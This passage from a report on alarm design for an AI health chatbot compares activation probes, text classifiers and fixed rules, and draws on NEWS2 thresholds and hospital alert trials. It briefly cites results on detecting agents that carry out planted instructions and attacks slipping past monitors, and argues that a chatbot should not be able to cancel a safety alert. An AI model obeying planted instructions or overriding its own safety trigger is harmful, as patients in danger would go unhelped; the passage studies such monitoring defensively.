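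Any second check that can dismiss cases adds misses. If the probe flags 90% of emergencies and the second check recognises 90% of those, the system catches 81%. For a safety trigger, a better rule is to send the highest-scoring cases straight to a person and use the second check for those with middling scores. Cases the second check can't decide should also go to a person.

### Comparing the probe with text classifiers and fixed rules

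A text classifier reads the message rather than the model's activations, so it works with any model, including a commercial one whose activations the clinic can't see, and it keeps working when the clinic changes models. In principle, it could match any probe that receives the same input. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a model computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain information about the danger that the text lacks. The probe has a practical advantage because it uses the large model's analysis of the text, which a small classifier may not be able to reproduce.

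McKenzie and colleagues found that a classifier based on word statistics did far worse than their probe on the outside data. In Gao's retest on data from the same project, apparently the medical reports, the word-based detector had an AUROC of 0.94, almost the same as the probe's. Gao then set thresholds in advance to keep false alarms within a fixed limit and measured how many high-stakes cases each detector caught.

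| False-alarm limit | Word-based detector | Probe | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 38% | 50% | 64% |
| 10% | 67% | 65% | 74% |

At the stricter limit, the combination caught 26 percentage points more than the words alone, a difference too large to put down to chance. At the looser limit, the probe did no better than the words, and the combination's smaller lead could be chance. Combining didn't always help in Gao's other tests. For predicting whether a model would refuse a request, the combination did no better than the probe at the 5% limit. For predicting whether a software agent would carry out planted instructions, no detector caught more than 2 of 38 cases at that limit.

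Combining two detectors helps most when they make different mistakes. In the Anthropic tests, the probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. The probe and a small classifier together let fewer attacks through than a pair of text classifiers that used more compute.

Fixed rules can catch named danger signs. A rule might escalate every message from a woman more than 20 weeks pregnant who reports a severe headache and disturbed vision, much like a single calling criterion on a hospital ward. Physicians can read the rule, argue about it and know exactly why it fired. It needs no training cases, which makes it especially useful for emergencies too rare to provide many. But rules that match phrases handle varied wording and negation poorly. A search for "flashing spots" misses "sparkles in front of my eyes" and may flag "no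 flashing spots". Asking every pregnant patient a yes-or-no question about her vision avoids much of this problem.

The clinic should compare the probe, the text classifier and the combination of the two on its own messages, at a false-positive rate that its reviewers can handle. If adding the probe catches no more emergencies, the clinic can use the text classifier alone, which is easier to maintain. If the combination does better, the clinic can use a weighted average of the two scores, with the weights chosen on cases kept out of the final test.

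Fixed rules should stay out of that average, because a low score from another detector could offset a sign that physicians have already decided needs a response. A match on any one rule should be enough to send a case to reviewers. Suppose the clinic's probe catches 8 of 10 emergencies with 18 false alarms, and the rules catch 1 of the 2 it missed while flagging 3 more harmless messages. Reviewers then read 30 messages instead of 26 and find 9 emergencies instead of 8.

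## Setting thresholds and levels of response

Once a detector is in place, the clinic has to decide which scores should trigger a request for help, who should help and how soon. Hospitals make the same decisions about vital signs. Since 2019, the National Health Service in England has required its acute hospitals to use one system for adults, the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), which converts readings into points and assigns a response to each total.

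### How NEWS2 works

A nurse takes six readings and records whether the patient needs extra oxygen. The table gives the points from the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) and applies them to an invented patient, a 70-year-old man two days after bowel surgery.

| Sign | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | The patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths a minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer; 25 or more | 22 (2 points) |
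| Oxygen saturation | 96% or more | 94–95% | 92–93% | 91% or less | 95% (1 point) |
| Extra oxygen | No | – | Yes | – | No (0 points) |
| Systolic blood pressure | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less; 220 or more | 108 (1 point) |
| Pulse | 51–90 | 41–50; 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less; 131 or more | 104 (1 point) |
| Consciousness | Alert | – | – | Newly confused or not fully awake | Alert (0 points) |
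| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0; 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less | 38.3 (1 point) |

His total is 6. None of his readings meets the single-sign calling criteria described earlier, such as a heart rate over 140, but several are slightly abnormal. A patient can reach a total of 12 without any sign scoring 3.

The total determines who comes and how often nurses repeat the readings.

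| Result | Response | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Routine care | At least every 12 hours |
| 1–4 | A nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to escalate | At least every 4–6 hours |
| 3 points for any one sign | A clinician, usually a ward doctor, reviews the patient urgently | At least hourly |
| 5–6 | A clinician trained in acute illness makes an urgent assessment | At least hourly |
| 7 or more | A team with critical care skills makes an emergency assessment | Continuous |

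The Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 2* (2017) classes the man's total of 6 as medium risk. If he also became confused, he would gain 3 points and need the emergency team.

In the first version of the score, from 2012, 3 points for a single sign required the same response as a total of 5. The Royal College changed this after an analysis of a large patient database found that escalating on single extreme values would have raised the workload by 40% and the detection of bad outcomes by only 3%. A doctor is still called for a single extreme value, but at a lower level of alert. Staff who are worried about a patient can escalate whatever the score.

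### Accuracy and workload on the wards

Before the original launch, the score's developers tested it on almost 200,000 sets of readings from one hospital. The score outperformed 33 other early-warning scores at identifying patients who would die, have a cardiac arrest or go to intensive care unexpectedly within 24 hours. But a score that ranks patients well can still produce more alarms than staff can answer.

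In *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues (2022) examined about 100,000 admissions to a hospital in Birmingham. For the main analysis, they took the first NEWS2 score in each 24 hours of a patient's stay and checked whether death or an unplanned move to intensive care followed within a day. After they excluded patients with a decision against resuscitation, 258,678 scores remained, of which 580 preceded one of these events.

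| Threshold | Scores flagged | Events caught | Sensitivity | Reviews per event caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 53,713 | 383 | 66% | 141 |
| 5 or more, or 3 points for one sign | 21,833 | 288 | 50% | 76 |
| 5 or more | 13,793 | 268 | 46% | 52 |
| 7 or more | 3,824 | 153 | 26% | 25 |

At the threshold of 5, the false-positive rate was only about 5%, but the positive predictive value was 1.9%. Adding single extreme values as a trigger would have produced 8,040 more reviews and caught 20 more events, or about one for every 400 extra reviews. These figures support the Royal College's decision to downgrade that trigger.

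Nurses recorded an average of 4.5 scores per patient per day. If every score that reached the threshold of 5 triggered an alert, there would be 37.6 alerts a day for every 100 patients. If each response took an hour, the hospital would need 7.8 full-time clinicians per 100 beds to answer every alert, or 2.6 if it limited responses to one per patient per day. The one-hour figure comes from a single Dutch surgical ward, so these staffing estimates are rough.

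The low predictive value partly reflects the choice of outcome. Staff in Birmingham were already responding to alerts from an older score, and their treatment may have prevented some events. Any patients whose events were prevented count as false alarms, as do patients who needed urgent antibiotics but stayed on the ward. Goodacre, Sutton and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of the National Early Warning Score version 2 (NEWS2)*, used an outcome closer to the purpose of an alarm, which was whether an emergency patient received, or should have received, time-critical treatment. The clinic should likewise count a trigger as a success when a patient needed a phone call and got one, even if nothing bad happened afterwards.

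The choice of patients also affects measured accuracy. In Birmingham, 88% of deaths outside intensive care were among people with a decision against resuscitation, so a study that includes them measures something different from one that excludes them. Pankhurst and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.85 using every score but 0.78 using only the first of each day. They attribute the difference to staff more often measuring patients they already know to be at risk. *NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system to identify critically ill medical patients* reports an AUROC for death of only 0.69 among 1,586 emergency patients already triaged into the two most urgent groups.

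Evidence that the National Early Warning Score saves lives is weaker than evidence that it predicts deaths. Scott, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, combined 11 studies and found that the odds of dying in hospital were 21% lower where staff used the score. They rated the certainty of this result as low. Of the 20 studies in their review, 17 only compared a period before the score was introduced with one after, when other things may also have changed.

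### What fixed cut-offs leave out

NEWS2 assigns 0 points for breathing to a patient who takes 20 breaths a minute and 2 points to one who takes 21. It counts only whether a patient is receiving extra oxygen, although *Dynamic early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration* cites evidence that including the amount improves accuracy. The paper also criticizes NEWS2 for ignoring trends. A patient whose total has risen from 0 to 4 since breakfast falls into the same band as one who has been at 4 all week.

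The same cut-offs also do not suit everyone. The Royal College advises against using NEWS2 in pregnancy or in children under 16, because their bodies respond differently to acute illness. NEWS2 therefore could not give a valid score for the pregnant woman with flashing spots. The clinic should check its probe separately in each group of patients, since one threshold may miss many more emergencies in one group than in another.

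Adjusting the cut-offs for a particular group can make a score less accurate. Some people with chronic lung disease have low oxygen levels even when stable, so NEWS2 added a second oxygen scale for them. Yet in *A comparison of the ability of the National Early Warning Score*, NEWS2 was slightly worse than the original score at identifying deaths within 24 hours among 48,898 admissions at risk of type 2 respiratory failure (AUROC 0.860 versus 0.881).

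### False alarms when danger is rare

The Birmingham results show how a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. The same thing happens in a large AI service. Suppose 500 of 100,000 conversations are dangerous, and the detector has a sensitivity of 43% at a false-positive rate of 1%, as McKenzie and colleagues' best probe did on their outside test sets. It produces:

- 500 × 0.43 = 215 true alarms
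- 99,500 × 0.01 = 995 false alarms
- 500 − 215 = 285 missed dangers

The positive predictive value is 215/1,210, or about 18%.

A second check can reduce both kinds of error if the first check is set to flag more conversations. In this illustration, the first check catches 85% of dangerous conversations and flags 20% of harmless ones, so it passes on 425 true alarms and 19,900 false ones. The second check keeps 90% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones.

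| | One detector | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous conversations caught | 215 | 383 |
| Dangerous conversations missed | 285 | 117 |
| False alarms | 995 | 398 |
| Positive predictive value | 18% | 49% |

The second stage has to examine 20,325 conversations, which is feasible for another model but not for a small team of nurses.

This calculation assumes that the two stages make independent errors, so that the second performs as well on flagged conversations as on conversations in general. That may be too hopeful, because the harmless conversations that the first stage flags tend to contain alarming words, which may cause errors in the second stage too. If the second stage also flagged 10% of them instead of 2%, there would be 1,990 false alarms and the predictive value would fall to 16%. Builders should therefore measure the second stage on cases that the first has flagged.

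### Deriving a threshold from costs

Whether 995 false alarms are too many depends on how much loss an alarm causes and how much good the response does. Let p be the probability that a case is dangerous, C the loss an escalation causes, L the loss if the danger is missed, and e the share of L that the response prevents.

If nobody responds, the expected loss is pL. If the clinic escalates, it pays C and still expects to lose p(1 − e)L. Escalation is worthwhile when

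C + p(1 − e)L < pL

which simplifies to

p > C/(e·L)

Suppose a missed danger does 100 times as much harm as an escalation, so L = 100C. If the response averts half the loss, the threshold is 1/(0.5 × 100), or 2%. If it averts only a tenth, the threshold rises to 10%. A response that averts less than a hundredth of the loss does more harm than it prevents, even if the danger is certain.

The formula in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, C/(C + L) in this notation, assumes that a referral averts the whole loss and counts C only when the referral is unnecessary. When L is 10 times C, it gives a threshold of about 9%, while C/(e·L) gives 10% if e = 1. A poor response, which lowers e, changes the threshold much more than the choice of formula does.

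The threshold applies to the least worrying case that the clinic escalates, while the positive predictive value is an average over all escalated cases. In Birmingham, subtracting the counts for scores of 6 or more from those for 5 or more leaves 6,541 scores of exactly 5, followed by 52 events, a probability of about 0.8%, or 1 in 126. A review that takes one clinician hour and averts a tenth of the loss is worthwhile only if an event is at least as bad as losing about 1,260 clinician hours. Many people would give up that many hours to prevent a death, but most of the events were intensive care admissions. Pankhurst and colleagues also warn that the hours are taken from other patients' care.

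The value of e can fall as alerts increase. At a threshold of 2%, reviewers might receive so many cases that they reach patients too late, and e could drop from 0.5 to 0.1. Cases with probabilities between 2% and 10% would then no longer be worth sending. False alarms can also make staff less willing to act, as some of the Ontario nurses hesitated for fear of crying wolf. The clinic can raise the threshold or pay for more reviewers, but it should record this as a choice about resources, because patients who drop below a new threshold are in no less danger than before.

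### Turning scores into probabilities

The cost formula needs a calibrated score, meaning one that can be read as a true probability. A probe trained on equal numbers of dangerous and harmless messages will usually overstate the danger in ordinary traffic. If it was calibrated on its training mix, and each kind of message looks the same in service, the correction is

true odds = score odds × (odds of danger in service ÷ odds of danger in training)

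The pregnant woman's score of 0.95 corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. The odds of danger were 1 to 1 in the training data, but they are 1 to 199 in a service with 500 dangerous conversations in 100,000. The corrected odds are therefore 19 to 199, or a probability of 8.7%. That is well above the 2% threshold for an effective response but below the 10% threshold for a poor one. On the same assumptions, the 2% threshold corresponds to a probe score of 0.80 and the 10% threshold to 0.96.

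The clinic should check the correction by having physicians read a random sample of messages in each band of scores. Small samples can't confirm that the correction is accurate. If 4 of 200 messages in a band are dangerous, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 5%.

This works even when a score is not expressed as a probability. NEWS2 totals are points, but in the Birmingham counts a total of 5 or more corresponded to a risk of 1.9%, and a total of 10 or more to a risk of 8.3%.

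*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* describes a way to set a threshold without calibration. Clinicians review a modest number of local cases and state how many unnecessary referrals they would accept to avoid one missed emergency. Software then tries each possible threshold and picks the one with the lowest total of unnecessary referrals and missed emergencies, weighted by that ratio. This works as long as dangerous cases tend to score higher and the relation between score and risk stays stable. If emergencies make up a larger share of the reviewed sample than of normal traffic, the software must also give the harmless cases extra weight.

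### Stating the costs to the model

The same study tested whether a developer could change a model's own decisions by telling it how serious each type of error was. The researchers used the vignettes from the ChatGPT Health test and 18 configurations of six models. They asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care in one query and for a yes-or-no decision about emergency department referral in another. Some decision prompts didn't mention the seriousness of errors, while others gave the seriousness of a missed emergency relative to an unnecessary referral, with ratios from 1:100 to 100:1.

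With a ratio of 5 or 10, GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health, sent roughly 50% more of the clear emergencies to the emergency department without making more unnecessary referrals. This suggests that its default decisions had made poor use of its own probability estimates. On a broader set that included borderline cases, the increase was about 30%, with slightly more unnecessary referrals.

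Models differed in how closely they followed the stated costs:

- GPT-5.4 followed them well even with minimal reasoning.
- GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely moved when their reasoning was minimal or switched off.
- Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction but by less than the prompt asked, especially at extreme ratios.

The models' stated probabilities separated clear emergencies from other cases with an AUROC of at least 0.95, but most were poorly calibrated. The clear emergencies in the main test were the same asthma and ketoacidosis cases as before, so the gains may not carry over to other dangers.

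Telling the model how serious each kind of error would be takes little effort and is worth trying for decisions based on its answers. It does not replace a threshold on the probe's score, because the model still makes the decision and may give this information too little weight, whereas software applies a numerical threshold the same way every time.

### Concern that rises or lasts

Under NEWS2, the response depends on the latest total, but some hospitals also respond to changes in it. Scott and colleagues list a hospital in Taiwan whose computers warned staff when the total reached 7 or exceeded the highest of the previous three. Under that rule, a rise from 1 to 3 could set off an alarm.

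Using past readings in more elaborate ways may bring only a modest gain. In *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU*, Sadanandan (2026) trained a neural network on hourly vital signs and laboratory results from intensive care. The network's AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.75 and 0.72 for two simpler models.

Subaharan, Venkatesan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Clinical Concern Trajectories in Language Model Agents*, tried three ways of handling past readings on a simulated surgical ward. A language model invented the patients' hourly readings, and a formula turned each hour's abnormalities into a concern score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.4 called for closer watching and a score of 0.6 for escalation. One system used only the current hour. Another smoothed the score:

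new concern = 0.3 × current reading + 0.7 × previous concern

The last added momentum and was meant to react faster to worsening than to improvement.

| System | Largest hourly jump in concern | Hours from concern above 0.3 to escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Current hour only | 0.38 | 2.5 |
| Smoothed | 0.13 | 2.0 |
| Smoothed with momentum | 0.22 | 2.3 |

Smoothing made the rise in concern easier to follow but gave staff no more warning. The averages and spreads Subaharan and colleagues report for warning times fit a sample of only six simulated patients, so the small differences could easily be chance. The formula is meant to lower concern more slowly than it raises it, but as printed, it uses the fast rate whenever any of three components falls. One of these, urgency, falls when a patient improves, so concern would usually fade about as fast as it built up.

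Smoothing can also delay help in a sudden emergency. If the current reading jumps from 0 to 0.8 and stays there, the smoothed score is 0.24 in the first hour, 0.41 in the second, 0.53 in the third and 0.61 in the fourth. The system that uses only the current reading would escalate three hours earlier. Designers should therefore keep the immediate threshold and add the persistence rule as a second trigger.

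The simplest persistence rule counts how many messages in a conversation cross the threshold. Suppose the detector has a sensitivity of 43% and a false-positive rate of 1% for each message, with independent errors. A harmless conversation of 20 messages then has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, but only a 1.7% chance of two or more. In a conversation with three dangerous messages, the detector has an 81% chance of catching at least one and a 40% chance of catching at least two. Waiting for a second crossing therefore removes most false alarms but halves the number of emergencies caught. The benefit will be smaller in practice, because messages from one patient resemble each other and false alarms will tend to repeat.

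The clinic can set a lower threshold for ending a response than for starting it. If a score of 0.50 starts closer monitoring, the software might continue it until five messages in a row score below 0.30. The lower threshold stops the response from switching on and off when scores hover around 0.50. Requiring five messages also prevents a single cheerful message from cancelling an earlier warning.

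### Three levels of response for the clinic

With several levels, the clinic should move up when the extra benefit exceeds the extra cost:

p > extra cost ÷ (extra share of loss averted × L)

Suppose a missed danger causes a loss of 1,000 units. On the same scale, automatic questions impose a burden of 1 unit and avert 20% of the loss, contact from a nurse imposes 10 and averts 50%, and an immediate call from a clinician imposes 60 and averts 80%. The questions are worthwhile once the probability of danger reaches 1/(0.2 × 1,000) = 0.5%. Moving up to the nurse is worthwhile from 9/(0.3 × 1,000) = 3%, and moving up to the clinician from 50/(0.3 × 1,000), or about 17%. The threshold for the nurse is higher than the earlier 2% because the questions already avert part of the loss.

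The table gives the probe scores that match these probabilities after the correction for rare danger. All the costs and benefits are invented, and a real clinic would have to estimate its own.

| | Level 1: ask and watch | Level 2: nurse contact | Level 3: immediate call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Software asks about warning signs and watches later messages | A nurse reads the conversation and contacts the patient within an hour | A clinician phones at once and arranges emergency care |
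| Cost | 1 | 10 | 60 |
| Share of loss averted | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Probability of danger | 0.5% | 3% | 17% |
| Probe score | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Other ways in | Scores rise over three messages in a row | Three messages in a row score 0.50 or above, a fixed rule matches or a member of staff is worried | A fixed rule matches and the score is 0.86 or above |
| Stand-down | Five messages in a row score below 0.30 | The nurse has spoken to the patient and closes the case | The clinician confirms that the patient is safe or in care |

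The pregnant woman's score of 0.95 alone would put her at level 2. Her headache and flashing spots match the fixed rule for late pregnancy, so she moves to level 3 and a clinician phones her at once.

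## Making escalation mandatory and limiting overrides

Someone or something has to set the clinician's call to the pregnant woman in motion, and hospitals have tried three designs:

- **An alert that informs.** The patient's risk appears on a screen or pager, and staff decide what to do about it.
- **A rule that obliges a person to call.** When a reading crosses a limit, the nurse has to call the team, whatever the nurse thinks of the case.
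- **A signal that summons the responder.** Software contacts the response team, and nobody on the ward has to act first.

### Trials of automated alerts

Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis tested the same algorithm in two trials, sending its alerts to a different recipient in each. *A Trial of a Real-Time Alert for Clinical Deterioration* (Bailey, Chen and colleagues, 2013) describes the first, which randomly assigned four of eight wards to receive alerts. On those wards, software paged the charge nurse, who runs the shift, with instructions to assess the patient and phone the responsible doctor, or to call the response team if the patient already looked much worse. On the other four wards, the software stored the alerts without sending them.

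The alerts identified the sicker patients, since 10.4% of patients with an alert died, compared with 1.2% of the rest. Sending the alerts made no detectable difference. Among patients with an alert, 11% died on the wards that received pages and 10% on the wards that didn't. This design required nurses to call doctors, but the results don't include the number of calls they made. Bailey and colleagues suggest that the nurses may not have called, or that the doctors may have had nothing to add.

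The second trial bypassed the charge nurse. In *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, Kollef, Chen and colleagues (2014) sent the alerts to the mobile phone of the response team's nurse, who had no other clinical duties and was supposed to respond within 20 minutes. They randomly assigned 571 patients to this arrangement or to usual care with hidden alerts. Rates of death (7.3% against 7.7%) and transfer to intensive care (17.8% against 18.2%) were almost the same in both groups, though patients in the alert group went home about a day sooner.

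This trial was too small to settle the question, since its results are compatible with anything from a halving of the odds of death to an increase of three-quarters. The same ward staff treated both groups, which may have blurred the difference. The alerts also seem to have changed care only modestly. The response nurse phoned the patient's own doctors for 29% of patients in the alert group and 20% in the other group.

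Kaiser Permanente, a US health provider, used software at 19 hospitals in northern California to score ward patients every hour. The software raised an alert when the predicted risk of deterioration within 12 hours reached 8%. A nurse working remotely, rather than ward staff, received the alert, read the patient's record and contacted the hospital's response nurse. The response nurse carried out a structured assessment and contacted the doctor. The remote nurse then checked that the hospital had followed the procedure.

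Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, compared 15,487 hospital stays that triggered an alert after the programme began and 28,462 that would have triggered one had it been running. Within 30 days, 15.8% of patients in the first group and 20.4% in the second had died. After adjustment, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme. The study was not randomised, as hospitals joined in stages, mostly in an order set by practical needs. Escobar and colleagues found no consistent change in treatment or monitoring that would explain the fall in deaths, and they could not rule out a broader change in hospital culture.

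A system that only informs staff still greatly reduced deaths in a randomised trial. Nurses who are worried about a patient often take extra readings and write extra notes. Software called CONCERN turns these charting patterns into a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list, visible to everyone treating the patient. In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 74 hospital units to show the icon or not, and left the hospitals' escalation rules unchanged. There were 181 deaths in 33,024 stays with the icon (0.55%) and 265 in 27,869 without it (0.95%). The adjusted death rate was 36% lower with the icon, while unexpected transfers to intensive care were 25% more frequent.

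The analysis counted a death only if it was the patient's first serious event, so it left out patients who were moved unexpectedly to intensive care and died there. This could make the icon look better than it was, because the icon increased these transfers. However, at the other group's rates, the icon group would have had only about 58 fewer transfers but 133 more deaths, so the extra transfers probably explain less than half of the difference in deaths. The units without the icon also included 12 intensive care units, compared with 9 among those with it. The raw percentages don't account for this imbalance, though the adjusted figure does.

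| Study | Who received the signal | Comparison | Deaths with the signal | Deaths without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey and colleagues | Charge nurse, told to phone a doctor | 8 wards, randomised | 11% of patients with alerts | 10% |
| Kollef and colleagues | Response team's nurse | 571 patients, randomised | 7.3% of patients with alerts | 7.7% |
| Escobar and colleagues | Remote nurse, then response nurse | 19 hospitals, not randomised | 15.8% of patients with alerts, within 30 days | 20.4% |
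| Rossetti and colleagues | Everyone treating the patient | 74 units, randomised | 0.55% of all patients | 0.95% |

The results do not improve steadily as the designs leave less to staff discretion. None of these trials compared two designs directly, and the designs differ in other ways that could matter more. CONCERN's warnings, for instance, come up to 42 hours earlier than those of other systems, according to Rossetti and colleagues, and they reach doctors as well as nurses.

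The CONCERN result depends on staff looking at the icon, which appears on the first screen they see when they log in. The pregnant woman has no team opening her record several times a day. If the clinic's software only colours her name red, it may be Monday before anyone notices. For a service like this, a signal that summons a responder is safer, even though the trials do not prove that it is the best design for wards.

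### What faster calls and answered alerts show

Several hospitals have replaced the nurse's call with an automatic one and compared results before and after the change.

- **A British district hospital.** Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, reported that notifications to the response team rose from 405 to 524. Deaths fell from 173 of 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 of 2,263 (6.5%).
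- **A hospital in Riyadh.** Balshi, Al-Odat and colleagues (2022), in *Tele-Rapid Response Team (Tele-RRT)*, found that resuscitations fell from 3.8 to 2.3 per 1,000 patient-days.
- **A hospital in Seoul.** According to *Automated alert and activation of medical emergency team using early warning score*, the time from an abnormal reading to the team's activation became significantly shorter.

Automation can evidently lead to more and earlier calls. The evidence that it saves lives is weaker, because staffing, patients and treatment may also have changed between the two periods being compared.

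*A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* gives a more general reason for automatic calls. In hospitals with response teams, most failures to rescue occur at the detection stage, where raising the alarm depends on individual bedside staff. High-reliability industries avoid such dependence by building in a second route, so that one failed part does not bring down the system.

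Clinicians widely use TREWS, a system that alerts them to sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection), but they still leave some alerts unanswered. They evaluate an alert by recording on its page whether they think the patient has sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians at five hospitals evaluated 53% of 31,591 alerts within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% in the end. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

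*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* summarizes a study by Adams and colleagues in which hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on the alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so it does not show how having alerts compares with having none. The two groups of patients may also differ in other ways, as in the studies of late calls.

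### Rules that oblige staff to call

Hospital staff often do not call for help even when a written policy requires it. Australian hospitals have had to meet a national standard on recognising and responding to deterioration since 2011 as a condition of accreditation. Bucknall, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Prioritising Responses Of Nurses To deteriorating patient Observations (PRONTO) protocol*, cite a survey of 10 hospitals in which 2 of the 55 patients who met the criteria for an emergency call received one within 24 hours. In another sample, staff escalated as hospital policy required on 58 of 109 occasions. These figures fit Shearer and colleagues' doubts about mandatory rules.

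The effect of mandatory calls on patients is also difficult to measure. New South Wales made calls mandatory in its public hospitals through a programme named Between the Flags, which uses observation charts with colours marking the readings that require a response. When a whole health system changes at once, researchers have no unchanged hospitals for comparison and must compare the results with the earlier trend. Escobar and colleagues describe a study by Chen and colleagues of 292 Australian hospitals with a response system based on manual scores. Mortality was already improving and continued to improve, with an additional gain among low-risk patients. Good results from hospitals with mandatory calls may also be due in large part to the team that answers. At Kaiser, for example, response nurses were on duty around the clock and had no regular patients.

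Hospitals that make calls mandatory usually let clinicians change the limits for a particular patient. This is sensible for someone whose blood pressure is normally low, but it can also disable the rule. At the Royal Adelaide Hospital, staff were supposed to respond to each abnormal reading by calling a senior ward nurse, the patient's own medical team or the emergency team, depending on the reading. In *Multi-Tiered Observation and Response Charts*, Flabouris, Nandal and colleagues (2015) followed 206 patients throughout their stay and counted 3,440 readings that crossed a limit.

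| Required response | Readings over the limit | Altered so that no call was needed | Unaltered, call made | Unaltered, no call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior nurse | 2,330 | 624 (27%) | 383 | 1,323 |
| Patient's own team | 825 | 314 (38%) | 180 | 331 |
| Emergency team | 285 | 120 (42%) | 99 | 66 |
| All | 3,440 | 1,058 (31%) | 662 | 1,720 |

Only 19% of these readings led to a call. Staff ignored readings at the lowest level most often. Clinicians had more often altered limits at the highest level than at any other, and a wrong alteration there could do the most harm. These counts do not show how many alterations were mistakes. Patients who died were more likely to have had a limit altered, but 28 of the 29 who died had a do-not-resuscitate order, so doctors may have had good reason to stop emergency calls for them.

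Repeated low-level warnings cause a different problem. Ede, Jeffs and colleagues (2019), in *A qualitative exploration of escalation of care in the acute ward setting*, spent 55 hours observing 12 British wards. Staff did not always escalate again when a patient's readings stayed at the same abnormal level, and some justified doing nothing by saying the readings were usual for that patient. Staff sometimes passed on abnormal readings without a recommendation, apparently just to satisfy the rule. A long run of identical warnings can mean that the patient is stable or that the first response did not work, and checking only whether someone made a call does not show which.

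### Calls based on worry and calls from patients

Escalation needs a second route for patients whose readings look normal. On one of the British wards, the nurses' two sickest patients had bleeding from the gullet, but neither had a score high enough to require a call. *Piloting a Nurse-Led Critical Care Outreach Service* lists signs that make nurses worry, including agitation, an unexpected course of illness, a patient who reports feeling unwell, and a nurse being convinced that something is wrong but unable to say why.

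In Adelaide, staff recorded worry as a reason for escalation only four times in 3,440 triggers, and made a call each time. This is weak evidence that worry leads to calls, because nurses may have recorded it only when they had already decided to call. The CONCERN trial is better evidence that worry is informative, because its software measured worry through nurses' actions and didn't rely on their willingness to phone. Rossetti credits the system with making nurses' instincts visible to the whole team in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*.

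Patients and relatives can notice changes that staff miss, partly because they know what is normal for the patient. Martha's Rule, which hospitals in England began to introduce in 2024, lets them ask for an urgent review by a different team. It is named after Martha Mills, a 13-year-old who died of sepsis in 2021 after her family's concerns went unheeded.

Earlier schemes give some idea of the workload. Albutt, O'Hara and colleagues (2016), in *Is there a role for patients and their relatives*, reviewed nine studies, most of which were done in single US hospitals and concerned children. Patients and relatives made an average of 23 calls per study over about a year and a half. In one of these studies, by Brady and colleagues, families made 2.9% of all calls to the response team, and 24% of their calls led to a transfer to intensive care, compared with 60% of clinicians' calls.

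Even at the lower figure, some of the other 76% of family calls may have been useful, since families may have identified deteriorating patients whom staff had missed, and a patient can need help without needing intensive care. But many calls concerned pain control, medication, diet or discharge, and every study reported poor communication as a reason for at least some of them. Five of the nine studies used a separate team to decide whether the emergency team should come, and the other four let families summon it directly. No study isolated the effect of family calls on deaths or other harm, so the case for them rests on their low cost and on the patients whom other routes miss.

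### The case against compulsion

The most immediate objection to mandatory escalation is that it could overload staff. The Adelaide charts produced about 17 triggers per patient stay. Flabouris and colleagues cite typical response team visits of 17 to 20 minutes. If staff had spent that long on each of the 2,382 unaltered triggers, the visits would have taken more than three hours per patient. The true figure would be lower, because one visit can deal with several readings and a senior nurse may need only a few minutes. Still, staff who skipped most of these calls may have been saving time for sicker patients. Escobar and colleagues cite a study by Bedoya and colleagues in which frontline nurses largely ignored an automated early-warning score that produced too many alerts.

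Mandatory escalation can also remove useful human judgement. In the emergency departments described in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, nurses received the sepsis alerts and decided which ones to pass on to doctors. They passed on about 55%, and mortality fell after the system was introduced. The authors suspect this arrangement helped patients while sparing doctors unnecessary alerts. Staff who must respond to every high score may also become less attentive to patients with low ones.

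Needless escalation can harm people. A patient may undergo tests or be moved to intensive care without benefit. A chatbot user who gets an alarming, unnecessary phone call may leave symptoms out of the next message.

These objections are strong reasons not to require a full emergency response to every abnormal reading, but much weaker reasons not to require a qualified person to look at a small number of high-risk cases. Kaiser's system took roughly the second approach. Its threshold produced one new alert a day for every 35 patients, a nurse read each record, and the doctor could still choose intensive care, palliative care or no change. Escobar and colleagues found no sign that this attention harmed other patients. Among ward patients without alerts, the adjusted risk of death was 0.97 times what it had been without the programme, with a plausible range of 0.93 to 1.02.

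The value of discretion also depends on who exercises it. A nurse at the bedside can see the patient's colour, ask a question and repeat a reading, and so may have good grounds for overruling a score. A language model that answers the pregnant woman works from the same message as the probe and cannot examine her. Its reassuring answer may sometimes be right when the probe is wrong, but if the model could cancel the alert, the same failure to act on danger that made the trigger necessary could also disable the trigger.

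### Override rules for an AI system

For the clinic, this means that software must send the alert and a person must assess the case, but that person may decide that no further help is needed. Five rules put this into practice.

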